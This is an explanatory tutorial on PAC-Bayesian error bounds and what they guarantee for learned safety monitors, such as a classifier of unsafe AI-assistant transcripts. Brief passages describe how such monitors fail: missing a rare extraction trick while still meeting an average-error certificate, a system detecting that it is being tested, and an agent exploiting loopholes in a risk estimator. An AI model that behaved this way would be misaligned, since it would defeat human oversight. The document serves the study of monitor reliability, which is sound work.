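# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds and what they guarantee for learned monitors

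## What a monitor does and what an error bound says about it

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on how often a learned predictor will err on new data. It combines the predictor's errors on a sample with a measure of how far training moved it from a reference distribution fixed in advance. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayesian bounds in the late 1990s.

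A monitor is a learned predictor that looks at another system's inputs, outputs or internal state and flags what is unsafe or about to fail. Examples include a robot's failure predictor and a language model that reads another model's answers and marks the harmful ones. Anyone relying on a monitor wants to know how often it will be wrong on cases that nobody has labelled yet, and an error bound is meant to give an upper limit on that rate. The bound is invalid if the theorem's conditions don't hold. Even a valid bound may be too large to be useful, and a small one may limit the wrong quantity, such as the average error when the overseer cares about missed attacks.

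Most of what follows uses one example. A company has 10,000 transcripts of conversations with an AI assistant. Reviewers have labelled each one safe or unsafe, and engineers use the labelled transcripts to train a classifier that must flag new unsafe ones.

### Risk, samples and delta

A loss function assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. The usual choice is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a missed unsafe transcript counts the same as a false alarm. This is convenient but often a poor fit. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire destroys a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000.

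The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new case from a stated distribution. With 0-1 loss, this is the probability of error. Nobody can observe the risk, but the engineers can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on their sample. A monitor that gets 200 of the 10,000 transcripts wrong has an empirical risk of 0.02.

To infer a monitor's error rate on future cases from its error rate on a sample, the theory assumes that cases are i.i.d., meaning that all of them, including future ones, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and every result depends on it. Fifty near-identical requests from one user violate the i.i.d. assumption, as does a new release of the assistant if it changes what the conversations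 look like.

Even a properly drawn sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The confidence parameter, delta (δ), is an upper limit on the probability, over draws of the sample, that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, if a thousand teams each drew their own 10,000 transcripts and computed the bound, at most about fifty would get a bound below the true risk. The sample is random but the true risk is fixed, so δ does not describe where the risk probably lies.

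### A bound for one predictor fixed in advance

Suppose first that the monitor is a list of forbidden phrases that someone wrote before seeing any of the transcripts. Each transcript then acts as a flip of the same biased coin, which lands on "error" with probability R, the risk. Let r be the empirical risk on n transcripts. We want to know how likely R is to exceed r by more than some margin s.

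Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, answers in a few lines. For any t > 0, the event R − r > s is the same event as exp(tn(R − r)) > exp(tns). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level to its mean divided by that level. For independent losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the mean of the left-hand side to exp(nt²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). The choice t = 4s makes this smallest and gives exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

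R ≤ r + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 10,000 transcripts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0122, so 200 errors give a bound of 3.22%. Lowering δ to 0.0001 widens the margin only to 0.0215.

A tighter bound uses the binary kl, the KL divergence between two coin-flip distributions with error probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when q = p and grows as p moves away from q. Its use comes from a classical fact about coins, the Chernoff bound: if the true error rate is p, the chance of observing a rate of q or lower, for q below p, is at most exp(−n·kl(q‖p)). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the risk lies above the empirical risk,

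kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

No simple formula solves this inequality for R, but a search by halving finds the largest R that satisfies it. In the example, the right-hand side is 2.996/10,000, or 0.00030. For a risk of 0.03, kl(0.02‖0.03) is 0.00194, more than six times the limit. (A monitor with that risk would make 200 errors or fewer with a probability of at most about four in a billion.) A risk of 0.022 gives 0.00010, which is within the limit, and 0.024 gives 0.00036, which is slightly over. A few more halvings give 0.0236, so the bound is 2.36%, compared with 3.22% for Hoeffding's.

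The binary-kl bound is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's, because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², and replacing kl(q‖p) with 2(p − q)² gives exactly Hoeffding's bound. Seldin shows that the gap is widest when errors are rare. For a monitor with no errors on the 10,000 transcripts, Hoeffding's bound is 1.22% and the binary-kl bound is 0.03%, a fortyfold difference. Any monitor worth deploying should rarely err, so the binary-kl bound is the better choice here.

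### Why the training error misleads

If the trained classifier replaces the phrase list, we can still do the arithmetic, but the result guarantees nothing. Training selected this classifier because its losses on these transcripts were low, so those losses no longer behave like independent flips of a coin whose bias is the risk. If one transcript had been different, training might have returned a different classifier. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about Hoeffding's rule, and its simulations use the rule only as a diagnostic whose coverage needs checking.

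Seldin illustrates the failure with an extreme case. A university has 2n students, and a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n randomly drawn students and may assign "even" or "odd" to each ID number freely, so it can fit the sample perfectly, with zero empirical risk. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and its predictions for them are no better than chance, so the expected risk is at least 1/4. With n = 10,000, Hoeffding's formula would have given a bound of 1.22%.

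Large neural networks can memorise in this way too. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised the labels of standard data sets and found that ordinary training still drove the training error to about zero, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) recount in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. A monitor that makes no errors on its 10,000 training transcripts may therefore have memorised their labels instead of learning what makes a conversation unsafe.

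Selection can also happen after training. If the engineers compare twenty alarm thresholds on a held-out test set and keep the best, its error on that set is biased downwards.

### The price of choosing from a list

The threshold example has an exact remedy, because the list of candidates was finite and fixed before anyone looked at the sample. Let the list hold M predictors. Apply the bound for a fixed predictor to each of them, with failure probability δ/M instead of δ. The union bound is the fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. So the chance that any of the M bounds fails is at most M × δ/M = δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h on the list then satisfies

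R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

and it makes no difference how the engineers picked their favourite. Alquier describes log M as the price of learning which of the M predictors is best. The same replacement of δ by δ/M works in the binary-kl bound. For a chosen monitor with 200 errors in 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the prices are these:

| Length of list, M | ln M | Hoeffding bound | Binary-kl bound |
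|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.22% | 2.36% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4.23% | 2.69% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.90% | 2.92% |

Choosing among a million candidates raises the kl form of the error bound by little more than half a percentage point. The increase stays small as long as the logarithm of the number of candidates is small relative to the number of transcripts.

The candidates need not get equal shares of δ. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) explains that any bound for test data can be turned into a bound for training data by fixing weights P(h) in advance that add up to 1 and allowing each predictor h a failure probability of P(h)δ. The added term for h is then ln(1/P(h)), which is small for predictors given a large weight. Langford works this out for a weather rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With δ = 0.1, its risk lies between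 0.30 and 0.47 if the rule was fixed in advance, and between 0.26 and 0.51 if it was one candidate among others, with a weight of 0.1.

Weights on predictors lead to the quantity that PAC-Bayesian bounds use. For a distribution P over predictors, fixed beforehand, and a distribution Q, chosen after seeing the data, the KL divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

with an integral in place of the sum when the predictors form a continuum. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. Let P give four predictors 1/4 each:

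- if Q gives 1/2 to each of two of them, KL(Q‖P) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69;
- if Q puts everything on one of them, KL(Q‖P) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The second line equals ln M, the union bound's term for a list of M predictors, with M = 4. The first is smaller because Q is less concentrated there. The divergence is zero only when Q equals P, and it is infinite when Q puts weight on a predictor to which P gives zero weight.

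### Large networks, and numbers that exclude nothing

Neural networks can also be counted if their parameters have finite precision, and *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that capacity then grows linearly with the number of parameters. A network with one million parameters of 16 bits each is one of at most 2^16,000,000 networks, so ln M is about 11 million, and with 10,000 transcripts the margin in Hoeffding's bound is 23.5. Since a probability of error cannot exceed 1, this bound is uninformative. The classical refinement replaces the count with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of predictors can label in every possible way, but the resulting bounds are still loose. For linear classifiers on p features the VC dimension is p + 1, and the formula in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a margin of 0.28 for ten features and 10,000 transcripts, which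 passes 1 at about 230 features. For neural networks the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, and Dziugaite and Roy report that 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to push such a bound past 1 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The bound also grows with the size of the network, whereas *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that the actual error on new data tends to fall. Both problems arise because a bound of this type must hold for every network in the class, including those that memorise their training data.

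Evaluating a bound for one trained predictor and one sample gives a certificate, which is a numerical upper limit on risk that holds with a stated probability (say, a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99). A certificate is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest possible loss, which is 1 for 0-1 loss, because it then excludes nothing. To be informative, a certificate must meet the stricter requirement of being low enough to exclude trivial predictors and to bear on a decision about use.

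A risk certificate of 0.45 is not vacuous, but a monitor that satisfies it may still be useless. If one transcript in fifty is unsafe, a monitor that never flags anything has a risk of 0.02. The certificate therefore does not rule out that the trained classifier is as bad as that monitor, or much worse.

When losses are unequal, a margin that looks small can hide the same problem. If Seldin's fire alarm made no mistakes in 10,000 independent cases, Hoeffding's margin of 0.0122, scaled to a largest loss of 3,000,000 kroner, gives a bound of about 36,700 kroner per case. An alarm that always rings costs at most 2,000. The binary-kl bound on the same record is about 900 kroner, which does beat the alarm that always rings, so the choice of inequality can decide whether a certificate is useful.

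None of the bounds so far gives an informative certificate for the classifier trained on all 10,000 transcripts. The engineers could withhold some transcripts and validly apply the fixed-predictor bound to those, but the classifier would then have fewer to learn from. The PAC-Bayesian theorem replaces the union bound's ln M with KL(Q‖P), so the penalty depends on how far training moved from P rather than on how many networks it might have returned. This raises the question of whether the transcripts used to train a monitor can also certify it.

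## The PAC-Bayesian theorem and its proof

The PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds the average risk over a distribution of predictors. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a first analysis of this kind in 1997, and McAllester's bounds followed in 1998 and 1999. According to Alquier, the 1998 bound covered finite or countable sets of predictors, and the 1999 bound extended it to arbitrary sets, which neural networks with real-valued weights require. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) describes the theorem as a continuous version of the union bound.

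### Three forms of the theorem

The engineers fix the distribution P, called the prior, before looking at the sample, and choose Q, called the posterior, afterwards. For a neural network, P might be a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but P need not express a belief, and Q can be any distribution, not just one derived from Bayes' rule.

A Gibbs predictor draws a new predictor h from Q for each case and returns h's answer. Its risk, R(Q), is the mean of R(h) over draws of h from Q, and its empirical risk, r(Q), is the mean of r(h) over such draws.

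John Langford and Matthias Seeger found the form that most later bounds build on. The version here has a smaller constant, which comes from Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n i.i.d. cases, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The lower-case kl compares two error rates, and the capital KL compares two distributions over predictors. For a single predictor fixed in advance, the right-hand side was ln(1/δ)/n. The theorem adds two terms to the numerator: KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the posterior Q is from the prior P, and ln(2√n), which is 5.3 nats for 10,000 transcripts. The certificate is the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, found by the same halving search as before.

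McAllester's square-root form follows from the kl form in the same way as Hoeffding's bound followed from the binary-kl bound. With Maurer's constant it reads

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n ).

This is looser, but it makes clear that the certificate is the training error plus a margin that grows with the KL divergence and shrinks as the sample size increases.

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, developed a third form, which has an extra parameter λ > 0. For any λ that the engineers fix before seeing the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

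R(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −λ·r(Q)/n − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

The parameter λ sets how much weight training error gets relative to KL divergence, and a large λ gives training error more weight. Catoni's form has no ln(2√n) term, but it is tight only for posteriors that suit the chosen λ.

### The proof

The proof of the kl form defines one number that depends on the sample, shows that it is rarely large, and then uses it to bound the gap between empirical and true risk for every posterior at once. The steps are Maurer's, in a slightly different order.

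Start with a single predictor h, fixed in advance. The quantity n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) measures how far its empirical risk has strayed from its risk. Taking the exponential gives large deviations a heavy weight, and even so the mean over samples stays modest. For n of at least 8,

E_S[ exp( n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ) ] ≤ 2√n,

where E_S is the mean over draws of the sample S. For 0-1 loss, a short calculation shows why. The probability of exactly k errors in n cases is C(n,k)·R^k·(1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n,k) counts the ways to place k errors among n cases and R is short for R(h). When k errors occur, the exponential equals (k/n)^k·(1 − k/n)^(n−k), divided by R^k·(1 − R)^(n−k). Multiplying the two cancels R, and the mean becomes

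Σ C(n,k)·(k/n)^k·(1 − k/n)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n.

This sum does not depend on how good the monitor is. Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands on "error" exactly k times in n flips. Unless k is close to 0 or n, that probability is of the order of 1/√n, and there are n + 1 terms, so the sum is of the order of √n. Maurer makes this estimate precise with Stirling's formula for factorials. He also extends the proof to losses anywhere between 0 and 1 by showing that their exponential mean is no larger than that of a coin with the same average.

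The next step averages over the prior. The inequality holds for each h separately, so it also holds on average when h comes from P. Exchanging the two averages then gives E_S[Z(S)] ≤ 2√n, with

Z(S) = E_{h∼P}[ exp( n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ) ].

The exchange is valid because P does not depend on the sample. We cannot compute Z(S), because it depends on the unknown risks, but it is a single non-negative number for each sample, and its mean is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, Z(S) therefore exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. In the running example, this threshold is 200/0.05 = 4,000.

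So far everything concerns draws from P, while the engineers will use Q. The change-of-measure inequality of Donsker and Varadhan connects the two. For any function f of the predictor and any Q,

E_{h∼Q}[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_{h∼P}[ exp(f(h)) ].

To prove it, rewrite the mean under P as a mean under Q, with each predictor reweighted by P(h)/Q(h). This can only lose terms, namely those for predictors that Q never draws, so

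E_{h∼P}[ exp(f(h)) ] ≥ E_{h∼Q}[ exp( f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ) ].

We take logarithms of both sides. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithm, so the logarithm of the right-hand side is at least E_{h∼Q}[f(h)] − KL(Q‖P). Rearranging gives the claim.

To illustrate the inequality, let P give four predictors probability 1/4 each, and let f be 3 for the first and 0 for the rest. Then ln E_{h∼P}[exp(f(h))] is 1.75. If Q puts all its weight on the first predictor, the left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 1.39 + 1.75 = 3.14. The two sides are equal when Q(h) is proportional to P(h)·exp(f(h)), which here puts 87% of the weight on the first predictor.

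Apply the inequality with f(h) = n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)). Its last term is then ln Z(S), so whenever Z(S) is at most 2√n/δ, every Q satisfies

n·E_{h∼Q}[ kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so by Jensen's inequality the kl between two averages is at most the average of the kls: kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ E_{h∼Q}[kl(r(h)‖R(h))]. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

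Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the proof. He also shows that the exponential mean for 0-1 loss is at least √n for n ≥ 2, so removing the square root from the theorem would take a quite different argument. He improved the bound by replacing ln(2n) with ln(2√n) and the divisor n − 1 with n. He points out that for n = 10,000, this reduces a certificate's failure probability from 1/100 to below 1/10,000.

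Alquier presents a more general version of this argument, by Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand, in which any convex function of the two error rates can replace the binary kl if the matching exponential mean also replaces 2√n. One such function yields Catoni's form. Alquier also reports, from *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, that apparently no function beats the kl form on average by more than the ln(2√n) term.

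### What each assumption does

If the prior depends on the sample, the exchange of averages fails. If engineers train first and then declare a "prior" that puts all its weight on the trained classifier, Q equals P and the KL divergence is zero, so the bound no longer accounts for how closely the classifier was fitted to the sample. For Seldin's birthday predictor, which memorises 10,000 students without a mistake, the formula would give a certificate of 0.08%, although the expected risk is at least 25%. A prior trained only on data kept out of the certified sample does not cause this problem.

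The first step of the proof uses independence to give the probability of k errors its binomial form. Suppose that the 10,000 transcripts are really 100 different ones, each copied 100 times. A monitor with a risk of 0.1 then has a chance of about 1 in 38,000 of making no errors, and if it makes none, exp(n·kl(r‖R)) is about 10^458. The mean of this exponential is therefore at least 10^453, but the proof requires it to be at most 200. Catoni assumes independence but lets each case come from its own distribution, and he defines risk as the average error probability over those cases. To make a claim about next month's transcripts, the engineers must also assume that those transcripts come from the same distribution as the sample.

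The loss must also have a known maximum. If one case in a million could have an unlimited loss, a sample of 10,000 cases would usually include no such case, and the exponential mean could be infinite. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) proves versions for unbounded losses, but these need some other limit, such as a bound on the mean of the squared loss.

Finally, the theorem gives a useful bound only if Q puts probability only where P does. If P is a continuous distribution over network weights and Q puts all its probability on a single network, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. For this technical reason, the theorem is stated for a Gibbs predictor, and applying it to one deployed network takes further work.

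The theorem holds even if none of the networks is a good monitor or training has not converged. The labels may also be noisy, as long as the risk is defined with the same noise.

### One event for all posteriors

In the theorem, "with probability at least 1 − δ" comes before "every posterior Q". The order matters because, if it were reversed, each Q would have its own small set of samples on which its bound fails. With enough posteriors, these sets could together include every possible sample, and training could pick a posterior whose bound fails on the sample at hand. The memorising classifier's training error was misleading for the same reason.

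The only random event in the proof is that Z(S) is at most 2√n/δ. Z(S) does not depend on Q, so when this event occurs, the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously. Van Erven proves a version for a single rule that turns samples into posteriors, which is enough for engineers who commit to one training procedure. Maurer gets from one rule to all posteriors by considering a rule that picks a posterior violating the bound whenever one exists. Even this rule fails with probability at most δ, so the bound holds for every posterior with probability at least 1 − δ.

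The engineers may therefore minimise the bound itself over Q. They may also train ten classifiers, compute ten certificates with the same prior and report the smallest, still with δ = 0.05. For Catoni's form with a fixed λ, the best posterior has a formula, known as the Gibbs posterior:

Q(h) is proportional to P(h)·exp(−λ·r(h)).

With λ near zero this is almost the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the fewest training errors.

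This freedom extends only to Q. Trying ten priors and keeping the best requires a union bound over them, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The sample size must also be fixed in advance, so the engineers cannot keep labelling transcripts until the certificate looks good. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show how to turn any PAC-Bayesian bound into one that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. They also use a union bound, which loosens the result only slightly.

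The λ in Catoni's bound is easy to get wrong because it must be chosen before seeing the sample, but its best value depends on r(Q) and KL(Q‖P), and so on the sample. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues name two papers, from 2020 and 2021, that derived bounds with such a parameter for another class of losses and then optimised it without adjusting the bound for the choice. One remedy is to fix a short grid of values in advance and apply a union bound over the grid.

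Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found another remedy for losses between 0 and 1, which makes Catoni's bound hold for all λ at once. They apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula a second time, now to the two coin flips inside the binary kl. Writing a for λ/n, and for a risk R no smaller than the empirical risk r, this gives

kl(r‖R) = the largest value, over a ≥ 0, of −a·r − ln( 1 − R·(1 − exp(−a)) ).

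Let B stand for the right-hand side of the kl form. If the largest value is at most B, then so is the value for every other a. Solving each of these inequalities for R produces

R ≤ ( 1 − exp(−a·r − B) ) / ( 1 − exp(−a) ),

which is Catoni's formula with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The engineers can now choose λ after seeing the data, and the best choice gives exactly the same certificate as the kl form. So the two forms differ only in how they pay. Catoni's original bound saves ln(2√n) nats if λ was a good guess, and the kl form spends those nats to make guessing unnecessary.

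### What the forms give for 10,000 transcripts

The next table gives certificates for a Gibbs predictor that errs on 2% of 10,000 transcripts, with δ = 0.05. Catoni's form uses a fixed λ of 17,000, which is close to the best value for a KL divergence of 500.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Square-root form | Catoni's form, λ = 17,000 | Binary-kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.40% | 4.72% | 3.90% |
| 500 | 17.94% | 9.89% | 9.95% |
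| 5,000 | 52.04% | 50.64% | 44.83% |

A divergence of 50 nats equals the union bound's penalty for choosing among e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, equally weighted predictors, yet it puts the kl form of the bound only about 1.5 percentage points above the 2.36% that applied to a single predictor fixed in advance. At 5,000 nats, or half a nat per transcript, the certified error rate is close to that of a coin toss. The ratio of the divergence to the number of cases is what matters, so a divergence of 5,000 nats with a million transcripts would contribute the same amount per case as 50 nats with ten thousand.

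Catoni's form gives a slightly tighter bound than the kl form in the middle row, where λ was well chosen, and a looser one in the other two rows, where the best values of λ would have been about 6,600 and 36,800. Constants also affect how tight a bound is. McAllester's 1999 bound, as Alquier states it, has ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln n + 8 where the modern square-root form has ln(2√n/δ), and it would give 8.5% in the first row instead of 7.4%.

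The advantage of the kl form at low error rates becomes clearer in a simpler bound that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive from it. With B as above,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + B + √( 2·r(Q)·B ).

This gives 4.1% and 11.6% in the first two rows, not far above the exact values. The square root now contains the training error, so when that error is zero only B remains, and B shrinks as 1/n (apart from a logarithm) instead of 1/√n. For a Gibbs predictor with no training errors and a divergence of 500, the kl form would give a certificate of 5.0% and the square-root form 15.9%.

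The kl form can mislead because its certificate always stays below 1, since kl(0.02‖R) grows without limit as R approaches 1. At a divergence of 50,000 nats, the certificate would be 99.4%, while the square-root form gives 160%. Only the second meets the definition of vacuous, but the first is just as useless. Even the 3.90% in the table does not rule out the earlier example of a monitor that never flags anything and has a risk of 2%.

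### What the guarantee covers

The 3.90% certificate comes from a procedure that draws 10,000 i.i.d. transcripts, chooses Q and computes the certificate. The procedure is guaranteed to produce a number below the true R(Q) for at most 5% of samples. R(Q) is an average over the cases in the distribution and then over the predictors in the posterior.

As with the earlier bounds, the 5% is a failure probability for the procedure, not for this particular monitor. To say the monitor is safe with 95% probability, we would need a starting belief about its risk, which the theorem does not use. A risk of 3.90% is an average error rate. It does not show that the monitor is safe, because whether the errors are dangerous depends on which transcripts they occur in.

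A posterior with low average risk can still include bad predictors. If R(Q) is at most 3.90%, Markov's inequality allows up to half of the draws from Q to have a risk of 7.8%, or a tenth of them to have a risk of 39%. Alquier gives a related bound for a single draw, which holds with high probability over the sample and the draw together. This bound replaces the KL divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)), where h is the predictor drawn.

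The average over cases hides more. Suppose that one transcript in fifty contains a particular trick for extracting dangerous instructions. Missing the trick every time would add only 2 percentage points to the monitor's risk, which is less than the certified 3.90%. A certificate limits the error rate within a group of cases only to the certificate divided by the group's share of all cases. Here that is 195%, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%, and the certificate gives no limit for a single transcript either.

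A certificate also does not show whether a better monitor was available. Alquier distinguishes empirical bounds, which can be computed from the data, from oracle bounds, which compare the chosen predictor with the best one in the set. In the oracle bound for a list of M predictors and a suitable Gibbs posterior, the average risk exceeds the lowest risk on the list by at most √(ln M / 2n). For a thousand candidates and 10,000 transcripts, that is 1.9 percentage points. Since the lowest risk is unknown, the oracle bound yields no certificate, but engineers can use it to judge whether collecting more labels would help.

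### A bound for each context

An overseer would often prefer a limit on the probability that a particular answer or action causes harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that safety tests are spot checks. A system that passes them may still be dangerous, because conditions in use may differ from the test, attackers may be more inventive than the testers, or the system may detect that it is being tested. He therefore wants to evaluate risk case by case while the system is running, and block any action whose risk is too high.

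*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025) derives bounds for this purpose. It illustrates the idea with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that expert, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper limit because the correct estimate cannot be higher. The bounds refine this limit by disregarding experts whose theories have become implausible.

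A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, and it assigns a probability of harm to every context, such as an action in a given situation. There is a countable set of theories, each with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data come in. The posterior therefore has to come from Bayes' rule, unlike Q in the PAC-Bayesian theorem.

For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues consider the theory that maximises the product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. They prove that, once the sample is large enough, the probability of harm this theory predicts in a context is at least the true probability. The theorem does not specify how large the sample must be, so a user never knows whether the guarantee applies yet.

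Their second result does not assume i.i.d. data. The proof starts from the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight does not increase on average as data accumulate. An extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. We then rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in this set. The highest harm probability that any theory in the set predicts is then an upper bound on the true harm probability in every context. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005, which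 lets in many theories that predict a high probability of harm.

The paper's experiment shows the drawbacks of this. An agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the episode ends in an "explosion" if a reward exceeds a threshold. The problem is small enough for exact Bayesian updating over the 1,024 possible reward vectors. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated that probability when α was large. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as averaging the harm estimates over the posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

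The bound for each context assumes that the true theory is in the set and has positive prior weight. Nobody can check this for conversations with an AI assistant, where a true theory would have to describe how users write and which answers lead to harm. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. In the PAC-Bayesian theorem, by contrast, a poor prior makes the certificate larger but leaves it valid. Bengio and colleagues replace an assumption about how the data were collected with one about what the set of hypotheses contains, which gives them a bound that applies to individual actions, even under changing conditions.

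Their guardrail also needs the exact posterior, which isn't feasible to compute for problems much larger than the ten-action one. Bengio expects neural networks to approximate it, and to do so more accurately as computing power grows, even without more data. But the paper lists the approximation error as an open problem, along with the danger that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. A network that estimates the probability of harm is itself a learned monitor, and someone would still have to bound its errors.

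## How the choice of prior and posterior changes the bound

The PAC-Bayesian theorem holds for any posterior and any prior chosen without using the sample, but the bound grows with the divergence between them. Engineers can lower the divergence by choosing a posterior that specifies the weights no more precisely than the task requires, or a prior that is already close to good monitors.

### The divergence between two Gaussians

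Most PAC-Bayesian work on neural networks uses Gaussian distributions, because their KL divergence has a simple formula. Take a monitor with d weights. Under the prior N(m₀, σ²I), every weight varies independently around its entry in m₀ with standard deviation σ. The posterior N(m, s²I) has its own centre m, usually the trained weights, and its own width s. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m − m₀‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ).

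The first term measures how far training moved the weights, in units of the prior's width. For a million weights, it is 50 nats if each weight moves by 0.01σ and 5,000 nats if each moves by 0.1σ.

The second term measures how sharply the posterior specifies the weights. It is zero when s = σ and grows without limit as s shrinks, so a single network has infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior. A posterior a tenth as wide as the prior adds 1.8 nats per weight, or 1.8 million nats for a million weights. For the same million weights, the total falls to about 10,400 nats at s = 0.9σ and 100 at s = 0.99σ. A larger σ reduces the contribution from distance but increases the second term for a given s below σ.

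A wide posterior therefore keeps the divergence low, but it also adds noise to the Gibbs predictor's weights. Alquier considers a loss that changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. The training loss of the Gibbs predictor is then at most r(m) + L·s·√d, so s can be larger for a monitor that is less sensitive to its weights. This explains the interest in flat minima, which are regions of weight space where the training loss stays low when the weights change a little. At a sharp minimum, noise wide enough to keep the divergence low ruins the predictions, so the engineers need a narrow posterior and must accept a larger divergence. For the loss above, Alquier chooses s = σ/√n, which is narrow enough to add 4.1 nats per weight to the divergence with 10,000 transcripts.

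Flatness in weight space can be misleading, however. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, consider a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But suppose the prior is N(0, I) and the posterior is centred on w₁ = w₂ = 1 with width 0.1. Rescaling only the posterior in this way raises the divergence from 4.6 to 54 nats. They prove that the theorem remains valid with the smallest divergence over all such rescalings of prior and posterior. In their experiments, their algorithm for finding this minimum typically cut the divergence to about a quarter.

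### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed λ, Catoni's form of the bound increases with λ·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), and the Gibbs posterior minimises this sum. With Z for the mean of exp(−λ·r(h)) over the prior, it is

Q*(h) = P(h)·exp(−λ·r(h)) / Z.

To see that it is the minimiser, write out the divergence of any other Q from it:

KL(Q‖Q*) = KL(Q‖P) + λ·r(Q) + ln Z.

Z does not depend on Q, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising KL(Q‖Q*). This divergence is never negative and is zero only at Q = Q*, so the smallest value of the sum is −ln Z.

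Suppose a prior gives equal weight to four predictors with training errors of 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and let λ = 100. The Gibbs posterior gives them weights of 70%, 26%, 4% and almost nothing. Its average training error is 2.37% and its divergence from the prior is 0.67 nats, so λ times the error plus the divergence is 2.37 + 0.67 = 3.04. Putting all the weight on the best predictor gives 2 + 1.39 = 3.39. Keeping some weight on the other predictors adds 0.37 to the error term but lowers the divergence by 0.72.

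Nobody can compute Z exactly for a neural network. Alquier instead considers only Gaussian posteriors and minimises the bound over their centre and width, which is an ordinary optimisation problem.

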